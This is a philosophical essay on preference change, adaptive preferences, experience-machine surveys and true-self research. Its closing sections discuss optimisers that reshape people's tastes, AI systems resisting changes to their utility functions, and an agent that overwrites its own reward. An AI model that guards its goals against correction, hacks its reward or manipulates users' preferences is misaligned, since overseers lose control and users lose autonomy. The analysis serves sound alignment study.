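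Three of her characters come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he hears what his friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love the music. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system shows Finley one video after another about its joys, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

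Ammann thinks Daniel differs from Elsa because Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Finley falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the platform had commercial reasons for its choices.

The ability to stop the process has to include the ability to want to stop it. Suppose denisbider's machine gave everyone a button that halted the procedure, but began by removing any wish to press it. People could stop the procedure at any moment, but nobody would want to. Ammann's requirement counts against the machine only if people keep enough of their earlier preferences, for long enough, to judge what is happening to them.

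One reader of the posts argued that people take on the values of each new social group they join, mostly without choosing to and without being harmed. Another thought that a change could be acceptable without being legitimate, and compared it to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. An addict who checks into a locked clinic gives up the ability to change course because he expects to need protection from his own later choices. Ammann saw the appeal of this example. She granted that insisting on legitimacy means forgoing some good changes, and that she would refuse to press a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful. But she feared that abandoning the requirement would risk much worse outcomes.

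A third reader argued that people's ultimate values never change, because nobody wants their own to change, and that every apparent change is a change in instrumental values. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can lose something they very much want to keep.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the version of Ammann's argument that she presented at a machine learning workshop, says that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes of value either. A system that permanently held Bob to his original preferences would protect him from the conspiracy theories, but it might also stop him from changing his values legitimately, as Daniel did.

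In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use people's "preference-change preferences", meaning their preferences about how their preferences form, to separate permissible changes of preference from manipulation. A woman might be happy to become a vegetarian after reading about farms but furious to learn that a supermarket had made her one with hidden messages, even though she would want the same dinner in both cases.

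Franklin and colleagues favour preference changes that are not manipulative, serve the person's best interest and help with their own goals. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. On this account, it is acceptable to learn something or deliberately work on one's own character, but not to induce an addiction.

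These criteria don't always agree. If the machine announced its plans and explained every step, its victims would understand why they wanted the wire. It would then satisfy Colburn's criterion but fail Sunstein's. Requiring any influence to serve the goals people already have would also rule out the machine, but it would count against good teachers, who often give pupils new goals. And deciding whether a change is in somebody's best interest requires an account of what is good for them, so looking at the process doesn't avoid the argument about what is good for people.

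Preferences about how preferences form, like other meta-preferences, protect people from the machine only if we go by the ones they held before the machine changed what they wanted. Franklin and colleagues sensibly caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. But if that caution applied to preferences the machine had installed, the machine could defeat a mild wish to be left alone by making the craving strong enough.

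Two of the group, Franklin and Ashton, later took a different approach with Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and other colleagues in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They point out that the standard theory of rational choice covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. They also doubt that preferences can serve as the target for a general-purpose AI, since people's preferences change and depend on context. They would rather have each system follow norms suited to its role, such as those for a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those norms.

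This deals well with flagrant cases, since hardly anybody would agree to a norm that let an assistant rewrite its employer's preferences. But an assistant that talks to someone every day will influence what they want, and the people negotiating the norms would still have to decide which influences to allow. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose capping the amount of influence, which avoids sorting processes into good and bad. The cap could therefore rule out Daniel's love of jazz, if an AI tutor had helped him to listen, and allow a small, sneaky change to Elsa's tastes.

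The table applies four of the tests to the same people. The wirehead is an objector who had never felt any attraction to the wire until the machine made them lucidly content with it. The anti-wirehead is the victim somebody rewired to seek agony. The convert is a lifelong atheist who reads and attends services for two years, then joins a church. The child is the woman whose parents raised her in their faith. "Not excluded" means only that Mele's condition gives no reason to deny that the preference is the person's own.

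| | Frankfurt: do they endorse it now? | Mele: did manipulation overturn their values? | Christman in 1991: did they resist, or would they have? | Ammann: did they direct the change, and could they have stopped it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wirehead | Own | Not own | Not own | Illegitimate |
| Anti-wirehead | Not own if merely driven to seek pain; own if also rewired to endorse it | Not own | Not own | Illegitimate |
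| Convert | Own | Not excluded | Own | Legitimate |
| Child | Own, once she is old enough to endorse it | Not excluded | Not own if she fought it; otherwise hard to say | Unclear; depends on how free she was to question it |

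## Preferences adapted to what is available

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have, even when nobody has tried to change their minds. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences that form this way "adaptive" in *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982) and developed the idea in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

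Elster raises a question for utilitarians with the fable of the fox and the sour grapes. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, he loses nothing, by his own preferences, when they are kept from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his preferences can hardly justify keeping them from him.

### Adaptation and character planning

Adjusting one's wants to one's circumstances isn't always a mistake. The Stoics and Buddhists recommended it. Elster calls the deliberate version character planning, in which someone sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what he wants. The fox's preference instead changes "behind his back", because wanting what one can't have is unpleasant.

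Character planners usually learn to value what they have, while people who adapt unconsciously tend to belittle what they lack. A man in a disappointing marriage, for example, can learn to appreciate his wife's good points or dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down. Unconscious adaptation also tends to go too far, leaving people meeker than their circumstances require.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptive preference formation differs from character planning, but finds him unclear about why. The difference can't be just that character planning is conscious, because most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire to eat or sleep, and few of them threaten anyone's autonomy. Nor can it be that meta-preferences guide character planning, because meta-preferences can be adaptive too. Colburn's example is a woman who suppresses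 her wish not to wash the dishes because she wants to have no disobedient desires. She may want that only because her society offers so little to independent women.

Colburn argues that adaptation, like subliminal influence, can be the real explanation of a preference only if it stays hidden from the person who has it. If the fox realised that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could no longer sincerely give their sourness as his reason. By contrast, a man who takes up swimming because he can no longer run can know why he did it and still love swimming. This seems the right distinction, although it is often hard to tell from outside which kind of preference somebody has.

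### Testing a preference by changing the options

Elster suggests two signs that a preference is not adaptive, one of which is the freedom to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay in her village and knows she is free to leave, necessity can't have produced her wish to stay.

The other sign, which he offers tentatively, comes from comparing how a person ranks things when different options are available. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be two sets of available options. Write *x* P₁ *y* if the person strictly prefers *x* to *y* when *S*₁ is available, and *x* P₂ *y* if they do so when *S*₂ is. Their preferences fail the test if, for any *x* and *y*,

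*x* P₁ *y* and *y* P₂ *x*.

A preference may fade into indifference, or indifference may turn into a preference, but no ranking may flip.

Suppose a hospital clerk hopes for promotion until the hospital closes its senior posts to people without degrees. Some years later it drops the rule.

| Posts open to her | How she ranks them, best first |
| --- | --- |
| Clerk, supervisor, manager | Manager, supervisor, clerk |
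| Clerk only | Clerk, supervisor, manager |
| Clerk, supervisor, manager | Manager, supervisor, clerk |

Suppose a woman would rather be a manager than a clerk, but comes to prefer being a clerk once the manager posts are closed to her. She fails Elster's test because her ranking of the two jobs has reversed. If she had only stopped caring about rank, she would have passed, and Elster would have credited her with a Stoic's self-mastery.

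The flip in the clerk's ranking doesn't by itself prove that she adapted. If she had stood in for the manager for a month and hated it, her ranking would have flipped because she had learned something. According to Elster, a preference changed by learning usually lasts when the old options return, whereas an adapted preference usually reverses. The clerk wants to be a manager again as soon as she can be, which suggests that her contentment depended on the rule. Elster admits exceptions, since an addiction can also be irreversible without the addict having learned anything.

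Her renewed ambition doesn't show that she has stopped adapting her preferences, either. She might just want the best available option. It would be better evidence if she also wanted to run the hospital, which is still out of her reach.

### When better conditions make people less content

Elster's main example against judging by satisfaction is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that industrialization raised people's standard of living but raised their wants even faster. The totals below are invented to fit his assumptions.

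| Total satisfaction | Before industry | Early industry | Industry with wider benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With pre-industrial wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| With industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Industrialisation lowers people's satisfaction from 10 to 6. Yet they wouldn't go back, because with their new wants the old life would give them only 3. A utilitarian who can use only people's rankings cannot say which life is better, since people with the old wants prefer the old life and people with the new wants prefer the new one. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction has to say that industrialisation was a mistake.

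Elster finds that unacceptable. He thinks some gains in autonomy are worth a loss of satisfaction, and points out that we don't want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. A committed utilitarian may disagree. Elster also concedes that some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic hopes, which a utilitarian could discount as resting on false beliefs.

The opposite habit, wanting things because they are out of reach, raises no such conflict. Someone who longs for London whenever he is in Paris, and for Paris whenever he is in London, would be both freer and happier without the habit.

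### Satisfaction among people who have little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that adaptive preferences make satisfaction an unreliable measure of how well people live. People who have been poor for a long time may have learned to want little, so a government that relied on their satisfaction could conclude that they needed little.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln, for less pay and with no chance of promotion, and didn't protest. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, women who were severely malnourished and lacked reliable clean water didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government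 programme to raise awareness, they began demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

The programme made the women in Andhra Pradesh more discontented, so it might have looked like a failure in a survey of satisfaction. Nussbaum would instead guarantee everyone certain central capabilities, or real opportunities, such as the opportunity to be healthy and safe from violence, and let people decide whether to use them. She still gives some weight to what people want, including the fact that the women were pleased with the changes and wouldn't choose to live as they had before.

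These cases support her to different degrees. The women in Andhra Pradesh learned facts about their health, so a theory that counts informed preferences could support the same conclusion without appealing to adaptation. Jayamma already knew that the men earned more but thought nothing would change it, so she may have stayed silent only because she saw no use in complaining. Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that this sort of criticism rests on a questionable understanding of preference utilitarianism. A preference utilitarian can ask whether Jayamma would take equal pay if her employer offered it. Vasanti's case is harder, because for a time she seems not to have had the idea that her husband was violating her rights, and someone without that idea can't easily say whether she would prefer to have those rights respected.

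### Adapting for good reasons

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person himself appraises them. For example, a footballer who injures his knee may come to love coaching. He knows he would never have tried it if he could still play, and he is glad he did. It would be odd to tell him that his love of coaching doesn't count because he had no alternative.

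Relying on the person's appraisal has the same problem as Frankfurt's endorsement test, since people may also have adapted the standards they judge by. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes one way this could happen, in which people change what they mean by the reasons behind a preference. For example, the hospital clerk may always have used "a good job" to mean one with responsibility. Now she uses it to mean one that ends at five, and she tells herself that she has had a good job all along. Her approval is sincere, but she hasn't noticed that her standard has changed. The footballer doesn't make this mistake if he admits that coaching is not what he used to want.

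Serene Khader worries more about what outsiders do once they decide a preference isn't really someone's own. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she points out that respect for people's autonomy is the usual reason for not overruling them. If oppression makes people less autonomous by definition, those with the least power lose that protection.

One of her examples is a teenage girl who leaves school to marry the man her parents have proposed. Girls where she lives can't get decent jobs even if they finish school, and marriage offers some security. She may dream of a career and still judge, correctly, that marriage is her best option. An official who assumes she has merely absorbed a sexist norm may give her talks on ambition, or stop the wedding and leave her poorer. If he asked her, he might find that she needs a job or a school without violence.

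Khader's 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, drops Elster's requirement that adaptation be unconscious and irrational. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person might be persuaded to change after examining it and living in better conditions. She wants public institutions to work with the people concerned to decide what to change.

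A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Khader treats the harm done by calling such preferences non-autonomous as evidence that they are autonomous. The objection is fair, because a description can be true and also dangerous when officials use it. But Khader's case against the official still holds, because he mistook the girl's choice between two bad options for a preference about how girls should live, and he would have been wrong about that on any theory of autonomy.

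### Whose rating of a disabled life should count

People who become disabled often rate their lives higher than people without the disability expect, though some adapt much better than others. If we discount adaptive preferences, we might have to discount these ratings too. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses disability and describes this difficulty for capability theorists such as Nussbaum, who hold that people are entitled to certain capabilities however satisfied they are without them. Critics reply that setting aside people's strongly held preferences insults their rationality.

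A disabled person may rate her life highly for several reasons. The disability may be less bad than outsiders think, because they picture the loss and forget the rest of her life. She may have found new things to enjoy. Or she may have lowered her standards, so that 8 out of 10 now means "good for someone in my condition". Only lowered standards resemble the fox's change of mind, and the rating alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

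The choice of who rates a life has practical consequences. Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit by multiplying the years a patient lives by the quality of those years, on a scale where 1 is full health. Suppose people with a certain kind of paralysis rate their lives at 0.9, while the general public rates them at 0.6.

| Benefit over ten years | By patients' ratings | By the public's ratings |
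| --- | --- | --- |
| Curing the paralysis | 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 | 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 |
| Saving a paralysed person's life | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |

Compared with the public's ratings, the patients' own ratings raise the estimated value of saving their lives but lower that of curing them. Neither group's ratings therefore always favour the patients.

The patients are better placed to know what their lives are like, and overruling them would require specific evidence that they had lowered their standards. But a patient's rating of her life doesn't show what she would like to change. She can rate it at 0.9 and still badly want a cure, or a ramp at the library. A council can build the ramp without telling her that her contentment is a delusion, just as Jayamma's employer at the brick kiln could raise her pay without deciding whether she had adapted to the old wage.

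### When an optimiser decides what is available

Consider two care homes whose residents love fresh fish. On an island, the ferry stops bringing fish, and after a winter of lentils the residents say they never cared for it. On the mainland, an automated catering system plans the meals, and its objective is

score = residents' rating − ½ × cost in pounds.

Fish costs £8 a head and gets a rating of 8, so it scores 4. Lentils cost £2 and at first get a rating of 3, so they score 2. But if the residents rate lentils 8 after eating them for a few months, lentils score 7. So, like the systems in the formal models, this system has an incentive to make the residents' preferences cheaper to satisfy.

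Elster's objection to judging by satisfaction applies to both homes. If the residents like lentils because they had no fish, their liking can't justify the lack of fish. Nussbaum's argument also applies, since a diet that left the residents malnourished would be bad for them however much they liked it, and for whatever reason. Khader's warning applies too, because a resident who praises the lentils may have adapted, or she may have decided that complaining is pointless.

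The islanders, however, have a good reason to adapt that the others lack. They can't get fish, so wanting it would only make them miserable. The mainland home could buy fish tomorrow, and each resident who stops asking for it makes that less likely. This difference doesn't depend on anyone's aims, since it would be the same if a lazy manager had forgotten to order fish.

Elster condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants "out of hand", but he doubts that rulers can usually manage it. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but in his view that benefit doesn't explain the contentment, which arises because the subjects find frustration hard to bear. When a catering system is trained on its score, the benefit can be part of the explanation. Training favours whatever menus raise the score, so the system may keep serving lentils because eating them changed the residents'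 tastes and so raised the score. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the system representing tastes at all. Whether or not we call it manipulation, Elster's reason for not accusing rulers of manipulation doesn't apply here.

An optimiser can also interfere with the test for adaptation. If the islanders' ferry starts bringing fish again, they can find out whether they still want it. The mainland manager could run the same test by putting fish back on the menu for a month, but a system that gained from the residents' love of lentils might do better by overcooking the fish. Denisbider's machine could instead make the taste for lentils permanent, and the residents would then turn down even well-cooked fish. By Elster's test, they would look like people who had learned that they prefer lentils.

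## Surveys of what people count as the true self

Philosophers who discuss whether a preference is someone's own rely heavily on invented cases, such as Mele's story of Beth, and expect readers to share their verdicts. Since about 2010, researchers have surveyed larger groups of people about such cases. Many of these surveys use Robert Nozick's experience machine.

### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose your experiences two years at a time from a large library, and once in the tank you believe that everything is really happening. Nozick expects you to refuse. He thinks people want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that other people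 didn't make.

Nozick argues against any theory on which only our experiences matter, above all hedonism, which says that only pleasure and pain make a person's life better or worse for them. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that his case works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse the machine, supposedly because contact with reality is good for us. If something else explains the refusals better, they no longer support that conclusion.

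Nozick's experience machine changes what people believe but not what they desire. A woman who wants to write a novel still wants to in the tank, and her desire is unsatisfied because she never writes one. Preferentism can therefore explain why she is badly off. It has more trouble with a wirehead if the optimiser has deleted his wish to write novels. Nozick later added, in 1989, that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it. If Nozick is right, the wirehead is missing something even though he no longer wants it.

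Nozick also describes a "transformation machine", which turns people into the sort of person they would like to be. It comes closer to the wirehead scenario because it alters the user, but it follows the user's wishes instead of replacing them. He thinks nobody would use it to become their ideal self and then plug into the experience machine.

### Already in the machine

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students whether they would leave an experience machine. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, his survey had them imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in one by mistake and could now be unplugged. Of the students told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose reality. The figure was 13 per cent among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent among those told they were really multimillionaire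 artists in Monaco.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) illustrates this bias with a study of electricity customers, some of whom had a reliable, expensive supply and others a cheaper, less reliable one. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 per cent of each group preferred the one labelled as their own, and only 6 per cent wanted what the other group had. People who refuse Nozick's machine may likewise be attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real.

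De Brigard's survey had only 24 students for each version. The 54 per cent was 13 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. He also didn't test Nozick's original version on the same students. And reversing the choice doesn't remove status quo bias, because the bias now favours staying in the machine.

Some reasons for staying plugged in aren't irrational. A person who unplugs may lose everyone she knows, and it would be strange to call her biased for hesitating, even if those people turn out to be simulations.

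### Boris, and a pill

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers tried to write a fairer version of Nozick's scenario. He gave first-year students in New Zealand one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's. In another, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Students given this scenario said which choice would be best for Boris himself.

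Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the machine offered Boris a far more enjoyable life, so people might value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore reran the survey with the two lives equally happy.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the experience machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences but leaves them in the ordinary world. Weijers (2018) returned to relationships in *Experience Machine Experiments*. He asked two groups of Americans whether they should enter a machine permanently, and told only one group that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

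| Survey | Choice | People asked | Chose the machine or pill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weijers, published 2013 | Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers, published 2013 | Machine for Boris, with much more pleasure | About 80 | 55% |
| Rowland | Machine for Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 10% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine | – | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Pill | – | 53% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Machine for oneself | 140 | 42% |
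| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 | 68% |

Weijers's slides divide the difference of about 40 points between Nozick's scenario and Boris's into three parts: 16 points from removing distracting details, 12 from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 from balancing the status quo. Status quo bias therefore seems real, but it explains less than a third of the difference. The distracting details mattered at least as much. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons the story had ruled out, such as the risk of the machine breaking down. Professional philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr. Some refused for the sake of a husband or son, although Nozick says other people can plug in too.

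Rowland's result looks like a victory for Nozick, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the survey because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had a decent reply. Most people explained their answer by saying that reality matters in itself, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A bigger limitation is that choosing reality cost Boris nothing. Let *r* be the value someone places on living in reality and *p* the value of the extra pleasure in the machine. They should choose the machine for Boris when

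*p* > *r*.

Rowland set *p* to zero, so anyone who valued reality at all would choose it. In Weijers's version *p* was large, and a little over half chose the machine. The two results are consistent if most people value reality but many would give it up for enough pleasure. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, likewise treats the responses as trade-offs, which don't by themselves show what has value.

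The pill is more like the wire than the machine is, because it produces pleasure without simulating a world. But someone who takes the pill can still see friends and work, whereas the wire replaces those activities. Hindriks and Douven also offered a pill that improves how well a person functions, and 89 per cent would take it. In 2021 Kelly Inglis asked about a scenario much more like denisbider's heaven, in which a machine gives everybody pure pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future.

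Most people dislike the prospect of universal wireheading. But everyone in these surveys answered with the preferences they already had, and denisbider's machine would remove the wish to avoid wireheading. The surveys also asked which life is better, not whether a wirehead's preference is his own.

### Changes that reveal who someone is

Psychologists have studied which preferences people see as someone's own by asking about the person's "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of them. In the first of three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014), participants read about people who had changed in morally good, bad or neutral ways, and said whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. For example, people tend to say that a man's true self has emerged when he stops neglecting his children and begins to look after them, but are less inclined to say so when a devoted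 father begins to neglect his.

In the second study, Newman and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives were each more likely to see someone's true self in a change that agreed with their own values. Participants in a related study read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with men. Liberals were more likely to say the desire was part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to say the belief was.

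Frankfurt's endorsement test gives the same answer in that case no matter who applies it. If the man rejects his desire on reflection, it doesn't count as his own. The conservatives reach the same conclusion, but probably not because they accept Frankfurt's theory. Readers' reactions to Heath's patient B-19 may depend on their values in the same way. A psychiatrist in 1972 might have thought that stimulation was bringing out the real man, while most readers now would think that Heath was trying to suppress him, even if they agreed about everything that happened in the laboratory.

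Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans and published the results in 2025 in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. Reviewers approved the methods before data collection began. The table gives each effect as partial eta squared, with its 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for, after excluding the variation due to the other factors in the analysis.

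| Effect on judgements of the true self | Original | Replication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good or bad change, when people had to choose between true and surface self | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
| Good or bad change, on a rating scale | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Match between the change and the judge's politics | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The effect of a good or bad change was smaller than before but still large, while the political effect was much larger. That may be partly because Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent instead of making everyone pick a side, and used a different rating scale. Politics in the United States may also have become more divisive in the meantime.

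Lee and Feldman also asked how far each change followed social norms. Participants were slightly more likely to see the true self in changes they thought society approved of, with correlations mostly between 0.07 and 0.21 in the first study and between 0.10 and 0.30 in the second.

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) found that moral traits matter more to a person's identity than other parts of the mind, including memory. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The essential moral self*, lists a successful 2025 replication that also compared morality with ideology and religion. Philosophers since Locke have often based identity on memory. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) point out that ordinary people's idea of identity gives weight to both memory and moral traits.

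This helps to explain why some changes of preference seem much more drastic than others. Mr. B. still seems to be himself after acquiring a passion for Johnny Cash, but Mele's kind woman, who wakes up with a killer's values, seems to be somebody else even though she remembers her whole life. Nozick's complaint that nobody can say what the person in the tank is like also depends largely on moral traits, since he asks whether that person is courageous, kind or loving. If the wire makes a father stop caring about his daughter, he may seem lost to us mainly for that reason, and much less because he is in bliss.

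There is less evidence from outside the United States. Lee and Feldman cite work by De Freitas and colleagues (2018), who found that people in several cultures, and even misanthropic people, tend to see the true self as good. Other researchers have found the same tendency in different age groups. But *Nina Strohminger’s response*, a reply to critics on a website about culture and cognition, acknowledges doubts about whether people everywhere think this way.

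### Disapproval and ownership

These findings suggest that a reader who finds permanent bliss shallow may conclude that the wish for it isn't the wirehead's own only because the reader disapproves of it. Denisbider, who regards the distaste for idle pleasure as a leftover from harder times, might think instead that the machine had freed the wirehead's true self from an old prejudice.

The same thing may happen with other judgements about people's minds. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) lists several that seem to depend on whether the judge approves of a person's behaviour, including what they value, whether they are happy and whether they have shown weakness of will.

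Asking how a preference arose doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Ebenezer Scrooge changes overnight because uninvited ghosts terrify him, yet readers of *A Christmas Carol* tend to feel that he has found his true nature. If the ghosts had frightened a generous man into becoming a miser, the same readers would probably say that the ghosts had broken him. People also seem to look harder for outside causes when they dislike the result. In one experiment, both liberals and conservatives attributed support for the rival ideology less to the person and more to the environment.

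People's verdicts about authenticity seem to depend partly on whether they approve of the change, so quick verdicts deserve distrust, especially when somebody intends to act on them. A doctor who wonders whether a patient's new wish is "really him" may be wondering whether she likes it. But the surveys don't show that such verdicts are based only on approval or disapproval. In the replication, whether a change was good or bad accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in answers. Most of the stories also concerned people who had changed without any machine or surgeon. A better test for the wirehead scenario would use the same secret procedure in two stories, making a generous man mean in one and a mean man generous in the other. If people said that neither man's new trait was his own, they would be responding to the procedure rather than to whether the change was good.

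A philosopher can also reply that a theory of ownership doesn't have to match the way people talk. A court can decide whether someone signed a contract under threat without deciding whether it was a good bargain, even if most people would more easily overlook the threat when they liked the terms. Similarly, whether a person endorses a desire (Frankfurt's test) or manipulators erased the values that opposed it (Mele's test) doesn't depend on whether the desire is admirable. If ordinary judgements confuse whether a desire is someone's own with whether it is good, that is a reason to have a theory that separates the two questions.

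The reply is sound but incomplete, because philosophers also use their reactions to cases as evidence for their theories. If their values shape those reactions, they may shape the theories too. Löhr's results give little reason to think that training protects philosophers from this, but they can at least check for it by changing the values in a story. Mele's kind woman is a risky case to rely on, because everyone disapproves of a killer. Beth's is safer, since few people disapprove of a philosopher who loves her work. Readers who still deny that Beth's devotion is her own are unlikely to be objecting to the devotion, though they may be objecting to the dean. To rule that out, one could ask them again, this time supposing that a brain infection had changed her in exactly the same way.

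## Judging a change of preference from before and from after

Nobody asked Beth before changing her values. If the dean had asked, she could have decided using the preferences she had, the ones she was about to get, or some mixture of the two.

### The murder pill

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, imagine somebody offering Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. They expect him to refuse. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an online reference entry about AI, spells out his reasoning:

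1. If Gandhi takes the pill, he will want to murder people.
2. He will then murder some, so more people will die.
3. Gandhi, as he is now, thinks this would be bad.
4. So he refuses the pill.

Gandhi may well expect to be content afterwards with having taken the pill, but a murderer's contentment doesn't make up for the deaths. He refuses for the sake of the victims, which requires no special attachment to his own values, so the argument works even for someone with no meta-preferences.

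For the same reason, the argument gives people a reason to refuse the wire only in some cases. A doctor who wants to rid the world of malaria can reason like Gandhi, because she would stop working on malaria once she had the wire. But denisbider's machine manages the world on everyone's behalf, and if it also got rid of malaria, she would lose this reason to refuse. She might still refuse because she wants to do something useful herself or to go on caring about other people, but those reasons are different from Gandhi's, and not everybody has them. A man who cares only about his own enjoyment can judge the wire by his present values and accept it.

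Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, applies similar reasoning to machines and argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books, so that it would then be working against its original goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes the same point about a chess robot, which would resist learning to value draughts because it would then play less chess. Philosophers call a goal "convergent" if it is useful for a wide range of other goals, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists preserving one's final goals among the commonly suggested examples.

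One exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is a system that gives itself a desire for costly revenge and lets its enemies know, so that they leave it alone. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds bargains made under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep part of its old ones if the alternative is destruction. In all these cases the system still judges the change by its present goals.

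A LessWrong contributor called erratio asks whether it would be ethical to force the pill on Gandhi if a serial killer were waiting under his bed and taking it would let him save his own life. By Gandhi's present values it presumably would not be, since he would rather die than become a killer. But somebody who knew that denisbider's machine would rewire them whatever they did might agree to a milder change that left them caring about their children.

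### Which agents keep their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and finds that it fails for some agents. In the paper's model, each action does something in the world and selects the agent's utility function for the next step. Let *u*₁ be the agent's first utility function, *u*₂ its second and so on. Each one scores *h*ₖ, the history of events up to step *k*, from 0 to 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

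A "hedonistic" agent scores each step with the function it will have by then, so it maximises the expected value of

*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …

A "realistic" agent scores every step with the function it has now, and correctly predicts how changing the function would change its behaviour. It maximises the expected value of

*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but it expects to go on choosing as it does now whatever it does to itself.

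Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent can't do better than to type the command, because it then gets the maximum score at every later step. Its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

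A realistic agent predicts that after typing the command it would have no reason to win at chess. Suppose good play scores an average of 0.6 per step under its current utility function and aimless play scores 0.1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, keeping the function is worth 6 and replacing it is worth 1, so the agent keeps it. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only modifications that leave its later choices optimal under its first utility function.

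An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself and might do so by accident. Many people are like this when they first try an addictive drug. They judge the drug by what they want now, but assume it won't affect what they choose next week.

Everitt and colleagues point out two limits of the theorem. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also doesn't rule out tampering with the program that reports the agent's wins, because the agent can do that without changing its utility function.

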